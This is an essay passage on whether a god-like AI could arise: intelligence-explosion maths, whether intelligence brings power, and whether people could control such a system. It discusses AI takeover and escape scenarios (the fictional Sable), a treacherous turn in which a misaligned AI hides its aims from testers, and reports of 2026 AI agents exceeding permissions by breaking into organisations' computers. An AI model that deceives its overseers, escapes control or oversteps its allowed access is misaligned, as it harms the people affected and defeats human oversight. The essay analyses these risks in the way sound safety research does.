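These equations also assume that AI improves continuously. In practice, someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". Suppose that A grows by A² in each generation. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. With continuous improvement, the same rule made A infinite within a year. If each generation takes a year, A remains finite after any finite number of years, because only finitely many generations have happened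 and each has added a finite amount.

Singular growth therefore needs infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord proves that it happens if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total
- A grows without limit as the generations continue

Whether there is a singularity depends far more on how quickly the generation times shrink than on the size of each improvement. If the times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their sum is infinite, and there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. If they shrink slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, they add up to about 100 times the first one, and A becomes infinite within that time even if the nth generation adds just 1/n.

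A 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows what this means in years. Suppose that AI takes over the research behind Moore's law, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The artificial researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, add up to four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need at least that long to make new chips.

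| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Time taken with no minimum | Time taken with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 | 16 times | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.88 years | 4 years |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | 3.996 years | 5.25 years |
| 20 | About 1 million times | Two minutes short of 4 years | 7.75 years |

With the minimum, the explosion turns into ordinary exponential growth after the fourth doubling, though computers still become 16 times faster every year.

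Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time. Developing a new way to print chips takes decades, and training a large model takes months. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but that can only help so much if the model stays the same. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up while machines take over the work from people, continue at a high but steady rate once generation times can fall no further, and then level off at one of the ceilings. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

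A graph that rises to infinity may also be less dramatic than it looks. A machine that gets 99 per cent of tasks right makes a mistake about once in 100 tasks, and at 99.9 per cent about once in 1,000. At 100 per cent, the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite, but only because the machine has stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord warns that this applies to a popular measure by the research organisation METR, which estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI fails half the time. An AI could have an infinite score and still be bad at anything METR didn't test.

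### Has the loop started?

AI companies already use AI to build AI. Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures from Anthropic. The number of lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in a research project. The model it tested in April 2026 did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated that its model Claude made them about four times as productive.

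These figures come from a company that benefits from impressive results, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since good programmers often improve a program by deleting code. In METR's survey, technical workers put their gain at between 1.4 and 2 times. More importantly, a fourfold gain doesn't show that progress is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, for instance if companies keep buying more chips. It can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees it speed up.

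Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would accelerate if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On past trends, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises an AI system's score by about 4.5 points. In their model, doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of algorithms. So progress can sustain its own acceleration if a gain of 4.5 points is enough to double research effort, or roughly 15 per cent more effort per point.

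The actual figure seems to be lower. In February 2025, AI gave programmers little or no measurable help. From then to Claude Opus 4.8, the score of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points. If productivity quadrupled over the same period, each point added about 9 per cent. For each point to add 15 per cent, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and they are least certain about the number that affects it most. They think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would put the true figure further below 15 per cent. But 9 per cent is an average, and the effect of each point appears to be growing, so the figure for the latest models could be closer to the threshold. Crossing the threshold would not guarantee an explosion. Ord's conditions for singular growth concern the whole future course of the process, so nobody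 can confirm or rule out such growth from a few years of measurements. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

Acceleration might also be limited to some abilities. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could start to improve rapidly at making algorithms more efficient while its judgement about less clearly defined problems improved slowly or not at all. A company could then have an intelligence explosion by its own measurements with little effect on the wider economy.

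The most striking recent result comes from one of these easily checked fields. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He steered the search but said that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, after running several independent checking programs. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The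 Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it will consider an award.

Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so the proof is good evidence that AI can help people do things they could not do before. It isn't evidence of an AI that improves itself, and a person chose the direction of the work. The proof also shows that people can check a machine's reasoning without being able to follow it, a distinction that the comparative sense of "god-like" can obscure. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all the arguments in the proof, but anyone with the right software can confirm that it is correct. No such software exists for checking a business plan or a new law.

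## Does more intelligence bring more power?

People who fear or hope for an AI that is god-like in the comparative sense usually imagine a machine far more powerful than we are, as well as far more intelligent. Power here means the ability to bring about what one wants, even when others resist. The claim that a more intelligent AI would also be more powerful needs a separate argument, because an AI could out-think everyone alive and still have little effect on the world if nobody acted on its ideas and it could not act on them itself. In the same way, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would change nothing outside mathematics until somebody used it.

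### Six superpowers

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists six kinds of task at which a machine might far outperform people. He calls the ability to do so in any one of them a "superpower".

| Superpower | What the machine would do very well | What it might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improve AI systems, including itself | Whatever abilities it lacks |
| Strategising | Plan, forecast and set priorities | Distant goals, even against clever opponents |
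| Social manipulation | Understand and persuade people | Human helpers, or release from confinement |
| Hacking | Find and exploit flaws in software | Computers, money and control of machinery |
| Technology research | Design new technology | Weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Do work that people will pay for | Money for hardware, services and influence |

Bostrom's list of six superpowers is a good answer to the objection that a program in a data centre can't act in the physical world. A machine that earned money online could pay a laboratory to make things for it, and a persuasive one could talk people into doing what it couldn't do itself. Bostrom argues that a machine wouldn't need all six superpowers at the start, because one that excelled at improving AI could give itself the other five.

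But Bostrom assumes part of what he needs to show when he calls these skills "superpowers". Being the best strategist makes you powerful only if better strategy makes a big difference, and a brilliant general with no army still loses. The case that greater skill brings power is strongest for hacking, because the target is software and an attacker can often find out within seconds whether an attack has worked. It is weaker for technology research, where somebody has to make each new drug or material and wait to see what it does.

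### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known argument that intelligence brings power compares us with other apes. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are for their size, but their brains are only about a third as big as ours. Only a few hundred thousand are left, and their survival depends mostly on what people do with their forests. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that intelligence is humanity's special power. If a fairly small difference between brains gave us control over chimpanzees, a machine with a much larger advantage in intelligence could presumably gain control over us.

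One problem with the comparison is timing. People have had brains of about the present size for perhaps 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they numbered at most a few million and lived by hunting and gathering. Their knowledge, possessions and numbers grew afterwards. Even a clever adult can be helpless without the right inherited knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior after living largely on a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely but the explorers apparently did not.

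Intelligence still matters, since chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate knowledge and have accumulated very little. But it seems to have brought us power slowly, through culture. An AI could skip much of that delay, because it learns from a large part of what people have written and one copy can pass on what it has learned to a million others. But learning from our books doesn't give it our farms, factories and armies. People will also be able to design AI, test it and decide what to connect it to, which chimpanzees could never do with us.

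### Is the world like chess?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. If intelligence includes steering, a superintelligence is powerful by definition. That doesn't establish anything about real machines, though, because a machine might predict superbly but steer badly, and we would then have to ask whether it counts as a superintelligence.

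Their better argument is an analogy with chess. Anyone who plays against Stockfish, a leading chess program, can be almost certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Yudkowsky and Soares think a conflict with a superintelligence would be like this. They tell a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that built it, acquires money and computers, gets people to work for it and eventually releases an engineered virus. They don't expect events to follow that story, so a critic who multiplies the probabilities of Sable's steps and gets a tiny number has not refuted them. Each particular way of losing to Stockfish is also unlikely, but the player will still almost certainly lose.

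Chess gives both players the same pieces at the start. The chess engine Stockfish can give a weak opponent a large advantage and still win, but under the rules it can't checkmate anyone with only a king left, however well it plays. The disagreement is therefore about how many resources an AI would start with, and how easily it could get more.

The answer also depends on whether we know all the rules. Yudkowsky has long used the example of an air conditioner shown to someone from the eleventh century. They could study the whole design and still be surprised when cold air came out, because they wouldn't know how pressure and temperature are related. A superintelligence might similarly use facts about physics, biology or human psychology that we haven't discovered, which is a good reason not to assume we have thought of every way a machine could gain power. But an eleventh-century blacksmith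 with perfect drawings still couldn't make the compressor or supply the electricity, so knowing a hidden rule isn't always enough to use it.

### Intelligence without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison with apes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. They point out that people today can do far more than their ancestors with much the same brains, because their technology is better. They see AI as another technology that makes people more powerful. On this view, a superintelligence should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own, rather than with unaided humans.

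Based on this view, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasts may already be close to as accurate as chance allows, and people have good reasons to resist being talked into things that harm them.

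They also expect AI to change the world slowly. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates their three stages with an example from law. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Each stage can take much longer than the one before. In slides for a World Bank audience, Narayanan adds that passing the bar exam is a poor measure of AI's usefulness to lawyers, who don't spend their days answering exam questions.

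The argument about diffusion applies well to AI as a product that organisations choose to adopt, but less well to a machine pursuing its own goals, which could act without an organisation's permission, as a hacker does. People with AI tools can keep up with a superintelligence only if they make decisions fast enough to benefit from the tools. If a person has to approve each move, an opponent that doesn't need approval has an advantage, as a chess program has over a player who can consult the same program only once an hour.

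### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between these two. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He suggests asking how much being smarter helps with each task, and what else the task needs.

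He names five things that can hold intelligence back. Cells, animals and machinery can only work so fast, and many experiments have to be done one after another. Some questions can't be answered without more data. Particle physicists, for instance, already have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them, and a superintelligence might not do much better except by helping to build a bigger accelerator sooner. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much further ahead than people can now. Laws, habits and governments also restrict what anyone may do, and some things are physically impossible.

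A simple calculation shows how much one unavoidable delay matters. Suppose a research project takes ten years, of which nine go on thinking and one on waiting for experiments. If w is the fraction of the time spent waiting and thinking becomes s times faster, then:

speed-up of the project = 1 / [w + (1 − w)/s]

| Speed of thinking | Time spent thinking | Time spent waiting | Speed-up of the project |
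|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 9 years | 1 year | None |
| 10 times faster | 11 months | 1 year | 5.3 times |
| 100 times faster | 33 days | 1 year | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 3 days | 1 year | 9.9 times |
| Instant | None | 1 year | 10 times |

Unlimited intelligence makes the project at most ten times faster, and most of that gain comes from the first increases in intelligence. Going from thinking 100 times faster to thinking instantly saves only another month.

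The obvious reply is that a better mind would design a project that needed fewer experiments, rather than run the same project faster. Suppose one of 1,000 samples is contaminated, a test takes a week, and the laboratory can run ten tests at a time. Testing the samples separately could take 100 weeks. But if you number the samples in binary, using ten digits, you can run one test for each digit, on a mixture of drops from every sample that has a 1 in that position. Reading each positive result as 1 and each negative result as 0 gives the number of the contaminated sample. The laboratory can run all ten tests at once, so the work takes one week with the same equipment.

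No mind could reliably do it with nine tests, though, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 combinations and there are 1,000 samples to tell apart. A week-long test would also still take a week. Redesigning a project can remove a lot of waiting that looked unavoidable, but the waiting that remains still limits how quickly it can finish.

Amodei accepts the reply, which is why he is optimistic about biology. He thinks intelligence will increasingly make it possible to get around the other constraints, for instance by using cells in a dish to learn what once required live animals. He argues that a small number of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and that smarter researchers could have made many of them sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He expects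 AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. This speed-up of about ten times matches the limit in the example, but he bases it on judgement. Some delays will remain however the research is designed. Amodei notes that if a treatment doubled the human lifespan, we might not know for a long time.

He worries more about power in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, where he imagines 50 million such geniuses taking ten mental steps for every one of ours. If they chose to, he writes, they would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". He argues that their lack of bodies would not stop them, because they could take control of existing robots or build new ones. They might not need robots at all, since people already do a lot for others they have never met.

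The two essays are consistent, and Amodei still says that the physical world could slow such a system down. Slow experiments delay a cure by the same amount whoever runs them, but in a conflict the opponent's experiments are slow too, so the advantage goes to whoever uses the time better. One of his five limits also applies mainly to AIs that respect it, since a hostile machine wouldn't wait for permission to run a clinical trial as a well-behaved one would. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Institutions that slow would hold back the useful work of a law-abiding AI and be just as slow to respond to a dangerous one.

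Amodei still expects AI's effects to lag behind its abilities. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI might be more capable than everyone within one to two years, but could take up to five years to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs.

### Out-talking the experts

Social manipulation has some of the best experimental evidence among Bostrom's six superpowers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The table gives the average change in rating compared with people who chatted with an AI about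 something non-political.

| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best of 1,154 people in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for chance, none of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

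In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

The AI seems to have won through speed. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups the number of claims closely tracked how much people were persuaded. Accuracy hardly mattered, because people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

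So the result is evidence that the AI has an advantage over us, but perhaps not that it understands human psychology more deeply. Speed would still be an advantage in real life, where an AI could also hold a million conversations at once. But among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations from either the AI or the humans.

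The experiments don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, since people give up nothing by agreeing with a policy and many willingly give small sums to charity. They are also far from the situation Bostrom has in mind, where a machine trying to escape would have to persuade a guard who had been warned about it to risk a career, or a scientist to make something dangerous. Hackenburg and colleagues tested paid volunteers who had agreed to read the messages and had no particular reason to resist them.

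### From knowing to doing

Persuasion can happen entirely in text, but most changes to the world require physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks, three of which model the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to two groups. One could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of the time, with their safety filters switched off.

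Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the group without AI. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in its favour only about 6 per cent of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80 per cent against 63 per cent. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data are consistent with anything from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes, the experiment would probably have failed to detect even a doubling of the odds.

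These models did very well on written biology tests, so the result supports the view that knowledge is not the same as practical ability. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The models also often gave wrong genetic sequences, and a beginner couldn't tell they were wrong. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of what they were doing.

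We can't infer from the experiment how far a much better AI could get. The models date from the summer of 2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. More importantly, the AI had to rely on beginners to do the lab work, whereas a superintelligence could hire experienced technicians or control laboratory robots.

Software can be made without handling physical objects, so greater ability should produce results there more easily than almost anywhere else. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared each programmer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier. They found that the gains from AI tools were smaller the further the work was from typing code.

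| What they counted | Output with all the AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved batches of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Versions released to users | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate that code from AI and human effort are very poor substitutes for each other, with an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25. In a simplified version of their model with a single stage, where code and human effort count equally, this gives:

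output = [½ × (code)^-3 + ½ × (human effort)^-3]^(-1/3)

If code and effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. An infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26 per cent, because the people who have to deal with the code work no faster. As in the project with a year of waiting, a slow step limits the gain, but here that step is human work instead of experiments.

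Getting people to use new products is a further obstacle. The number of new apps has risen in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps hasn't increased. Either the extra apps aren't very good or people haven't found them yet.

The study follows people who chose to adopt the tools, so its comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Eastwood also notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous tools, because those tools cannot release software themselves. Their makers chose that limit and could remove it. An AI that reviewed, tested and released its own code would remove most of the human delay, and the formula would no longer describe the work, though the AI would still have to find people who wanted another app.

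## Who would be in control

A very powerful AI might still do only what its owners wanted. People who picture a god-like AI often assume that humans could direct it, that it would control everything else, and that it would keep control of its own parts and goals. Each of these could be true without the others. For example, a perfectly obedient AI might have many rivals, and an AI that had conquered the Earth might lose control of its colonies.

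### Can anyone check that a program is harmless?

The makers of a powerful machine want to know that it will do no harm before they switch it on. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no general procedure can determine for every program whether it will do harm.

No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running that program would harm people. Suppose one could, and call it Inspector. For any program that only does sums, we could write a second program that does the same sums and then, if they finish, opens the floodgates of a dam above a town. The second program is harmful if the sums finish and harmless if they never do, so Inspector's output for it would show whether they finish. Inspector could therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

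This proof does not depend on intelligence. As Alfonseca and colleagues point out, we also have no proof that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war, and we use our phones anyway. They doubt we could be as relaxed about a superintelligence, because a learning machine's behavior is harder to predict. They extend the theorem to a single superintelligent machine by assuming that it could run any program and that its input, the state of the world, could contain any program. But the inputs that defeat Inspector are contrived, like an order to open the floodgates if a certain calculation ends, and nobody needs a machine that obeys such orders.

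The theorem also rules out only a perfect Inspector, one that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A more cautious Inspector could block every harmful program by also blocking some harmless ones. An Inspector that blocked everything would never let a harmful program through, but it would be useless. The theorem doesn't establish how many useful programs a cautious Inspector could approve, which is what matters in practice.

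To show how hard such questions can be, Alfonseca and colleagues describe a contest to find the tiny program that writes the most marks on a blank tape before stopping. The record for programs with five internal states is 4,098 marks, written in 47,176,870 steps. When the researchers wrote their paper, nobody had proved whether about 40 other five-state programs would ever stop. They reasonably thought a superintelligence would be even harder to judge. But in 2024 an online group that included many amateurs settled all the remaining five-state programs, and proof-checking software confirmed the result.

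### What a program does and how it does it

Harmlessness is one of many properties covered by a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, any property of what a program does, rather than how it does it, is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which works like the floodgates example. We write a program that runs some calculation and, if the calculation finishes, starts behaving in the way we want to detect.

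In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) doubts that Rice's theorem covers the properties we want in an AI. The theorem applies only to properties that programs must share if they give the same outputs, even when one is much faster than another. Fox thinks intelligence isn't such a property, because few people would have called ChatGPT intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question. He thinks the same of morality. If a driverless bus has one second to choose between a cliff and a collision, a program that takes longer has in effect chosen the cliff. Fox concludes that Alfonseca and colleagues were wrong to infer from Rice's theorem that no procedure could recognise a superintelligence.

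He is right about the theorem but, as he accepts, a property the theorem doesn't cover can still be undecidable. For example, whether a program is harmless and has an even number of characters depends partly on its text, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. But we can add a space to any program with an odd number of characters without changing what it does, so a checker for this property could also check any program for harmlessness.

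A time limit helps more. If a machine must respond within a second, we can run it on any one input and see what it does. But we can't test every input, because there are about 10^301 possible inputs of just 1,000 bits, or about 125 letters.

### Designing a machine to be provable

Engineers choose which programs to build, so they don't have to judge arbitrary ones. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says it would be hopeless to try to control a finished superintelligence we didn't understand, since it "might as well have arrived from outer space", but that this isn't the task. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can test every possible AI for alignment. They propose building AIs from operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring every AI to stop after a finite number of steps.

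Even pessimists accept that the theorem has this gap. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) considers confinement unlikely to work but notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs". When a journal published their paper in 2021 and the press covered it, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge made a similar point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which says that the argument doesn't rule out practical work on making future AI safe.

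For example, suppose a hospital pump uses a complicated program to work out each dose, and the last instruction replaces any dose above 10 millilitres with 10. We can prove that the program never orders more than 10 millilitres at a time, even if we understand nothing else about it. But this doesn't prove that the doses are safe, because 10 millilitres might be too much for a particular patient.

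This gap widens as the machine's job gets broader. Alfonseca and colleagues note that engineers have verified programs for restricted tasks such as train scheduling, but they think a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty can't be restricted in this way. They are right that nobody could verify everything such a machine might do. Its makers might still prove some useful things about it, but they can't prove that it never gives harmful advice until somebody defines harmful advice precisely. Today's leading AI systems are harder still to verify because they learn most of their behaviour from data, so there is often no instruction like the pump's for a proof to rely on.

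Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, suggests avoiding the problem by not building autonomous machines. He says a program that only answers questions has no will of its own and no goal except a correct answer. That would remove some dangers, but people also want machines that do things for them. And if people act on answers they can't check, the machine may have a lot of influence even without a will.

### Is good behaviour evidence of good aims?

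We don't usually demand proof that people are harmless. According to Yuan (2021), Alfonseca asked a reporter whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. No one can, but parents still hire babysitters, because they can read references and watch how the babysitter behaves. The obvious way to decide whether to trust an AI is likewise to test it many times and see whether it behaves well.

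Bostrom objects that an AI with bad aims might behave well while it is weak, because that is the best way to gain its freedom, and turn on us once we can no longer stop it. He calls this the "treacherous turn". Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's reasoning with an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that if a deer burns to death in a forest fire and nobody ever knows, its suffering seems pointless, so it probably is, and a good God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that we know too little about God's reasons to conclude that suffering is pointless just because it seems so. Bostrom similarly denies that we can conclude that an AI is benevolent just because it seems so.

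Critics say that sceptical theism proves too much. If you find an injured child in the woods, and for all you know her suffering serves some greater good, it is unclear why you should help her. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may have a similar problem. If an AI can hide its intelligence as well as its aims, then IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might already have been a superintelligence concealing its abilities. He considers two opposite conclusions and doesn't choose between them. One is that this suspicion is absurd, like refusing to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow, and we should go on trusting careful tests. The other is that Bostrom is right, and we should be even more worried than he is and stop all AI research.

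A calculation suggests a position between these two. Suppose an AI is as likely to have bad aims as good ones, and an AI with bad aims has a 1 per cent chance of revealing them in each test. If it passes 500 tests, the probability that its aims are bad falls from 50 per cent to less than 1 per cent. But if one in ten AIs with bad aims would never reveal them, the probability can't fall below about 9 per cent, however many tests the AI passes.

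So good behaviour is weaker evidence the more likely it is that the machine could deceive us perfectly. For Watson, that likelihood was close to zero, because nothing about its design suggested that it could plan a deception. For a machine that was god-like in the comparative sense, it might be high. But if machines improve gradually, we should get some warning, because they would probably be bad at deception before they were good at it.

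OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that some of their AI agents had done more than they were permitted to do, in some cases by breaking into real organisations' computers during tests. These incidents show that people can't rely on intended limits to restrain AI systems, even ones far weaker than a god-like AI. The incidents don't show that much stronger systems would seek power, or that people would notice if those systems did.

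Nobody can look inside God, but an AI's makers can also look for evidence inside the machine, because they can record every number it computes. Two machines might give identical answers while only one of them was working out what its testers wanted to see. Bostrom doubts that this evidence would settle the matter, because a clever enough AI would expect people to monitor its thoughts and would adjust them. But it would first have to think of doing so, and he accepts that people might briefly be able to catch it. A more immediate problem is that the numbers are much harder to understand than to record. Fox calls our understanding of the most advanced systems "pathetic". As that understanding improves, evidence from inside a machine could reveal some deceivers that no test of behaviour would catch.

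### One ruler or many?

A god-like AI that people couldn't direct would still have to overcome any rivals before it controlled everything. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and land allocation.

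A singleton could be an all-powerful machine, a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a world where everyone followed the same self-enforcing moral code. A machine might rule so lightly, for instance by only preventing wars, that people hardly noticed it.

Bostrom thinks that intelligent life from Earth will probably eventually form a singleton, a single authority at the highest level. One reason is that people have moved from small bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations, and a singleton would be the next step. But political authority has also split up at times. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Another reason is that a singleton could prevent arms races and a wasteful scramble to colonise space. That gives people a motive to create one, but they have had a good motive to prevent wars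 for thousands of years and still fight them.

His remaining argument is that whoever first achieved a breakthrough in AI could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. Whether this would work depends on the speed of progress. If one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, its AI is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Even the bigger lead is temporary if progress levels off, because the rival reaches the same level six months later. The leader would have to use its advantage within those six months, and some of what it needed, such as factories, might take longer to build.

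Özkural thinks a sudden leap by one AI is very unlikely, because experiments and manufacturing take time and the work would need at least the resources of a very large nation. He expects the whole world to take part. West (2024), in *Semi-Autonomous Godlike Artificial Intelligence (SAGAI) is Conceivable*, also expects "quite a few" god-like AIs. Competition between several strong companies makes this more likely as long as progress stays gradual, but a very fast intelligence explosion would favour Bostrom's view.

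Having many powerful AIs would not necessarily leave humans in control. In the eighteenth century, Poland's three powerful neighbours distrusted one another but still divided the country between them. Rivalry can limit some kinds of failure, though. Bostrom points out that people can leave a badly run state and other states can overtake it, but if a singleton goes bad, there is no one outside it to help.

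Even if every AI did what its owners wanted, most people might have no say. West thinks the outcome depends on whose wishes the machines serve. He fears that machines serving a rich minority will resemble Kali, whom he describes as the Hindu god of death and destruction, and hopes that machines controlled by democratic institutions will be more like Thor, the Norse protector of humanity.

### Keeping the same goals across light years

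An AI that had defeated every rival on Earth could still create new ones by sending copies of itself to other stars. The copies would remain part of the same power only if they kept the same goals.

There are good reasons to think the machines would keep their original goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI with a goal would usually try to protect it from change. A machine whose only goal is to preserve coral reefs has a reason not to let anyone alter that goal, because with a different one it might let the reefs die. Machines can also copy information much more reliably than living things can. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of its goal, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of damage in a year, and every year it repairs any copy that differs from the other two. It would lose the goal about once in 300 billion years, and a few more copies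 would make that far rarer. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would also involve only one or two rounds of copying, which limits how far errors could build up.

But two machines can have the same goal and interpret it differently. In 1896 the United States Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution's promise of equal protection allowed racial segregation on trains, and in 1954 it ruled that the same words forbade segregation in public schools. Copies of the reef-preserving machine could diverge in a similar way, with each still following the original goal as it understood it. One might reach a planet with no coral and decide to grow some. Another might accept a simulated reef, or an alien organism similar enough to coral.

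An AI that sent out colonies could not easily correct one whose goals changed. If the colony were 1,000 light years away, news of the change would take at least 1,000 years to arrive, and any reply would take as long again. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might last forever if surveillance and mind control let it prevent every internal challenge. That is more plausible on one planet than across a galaxy, where a challenger could have centuries to prepare before anyone else knew.

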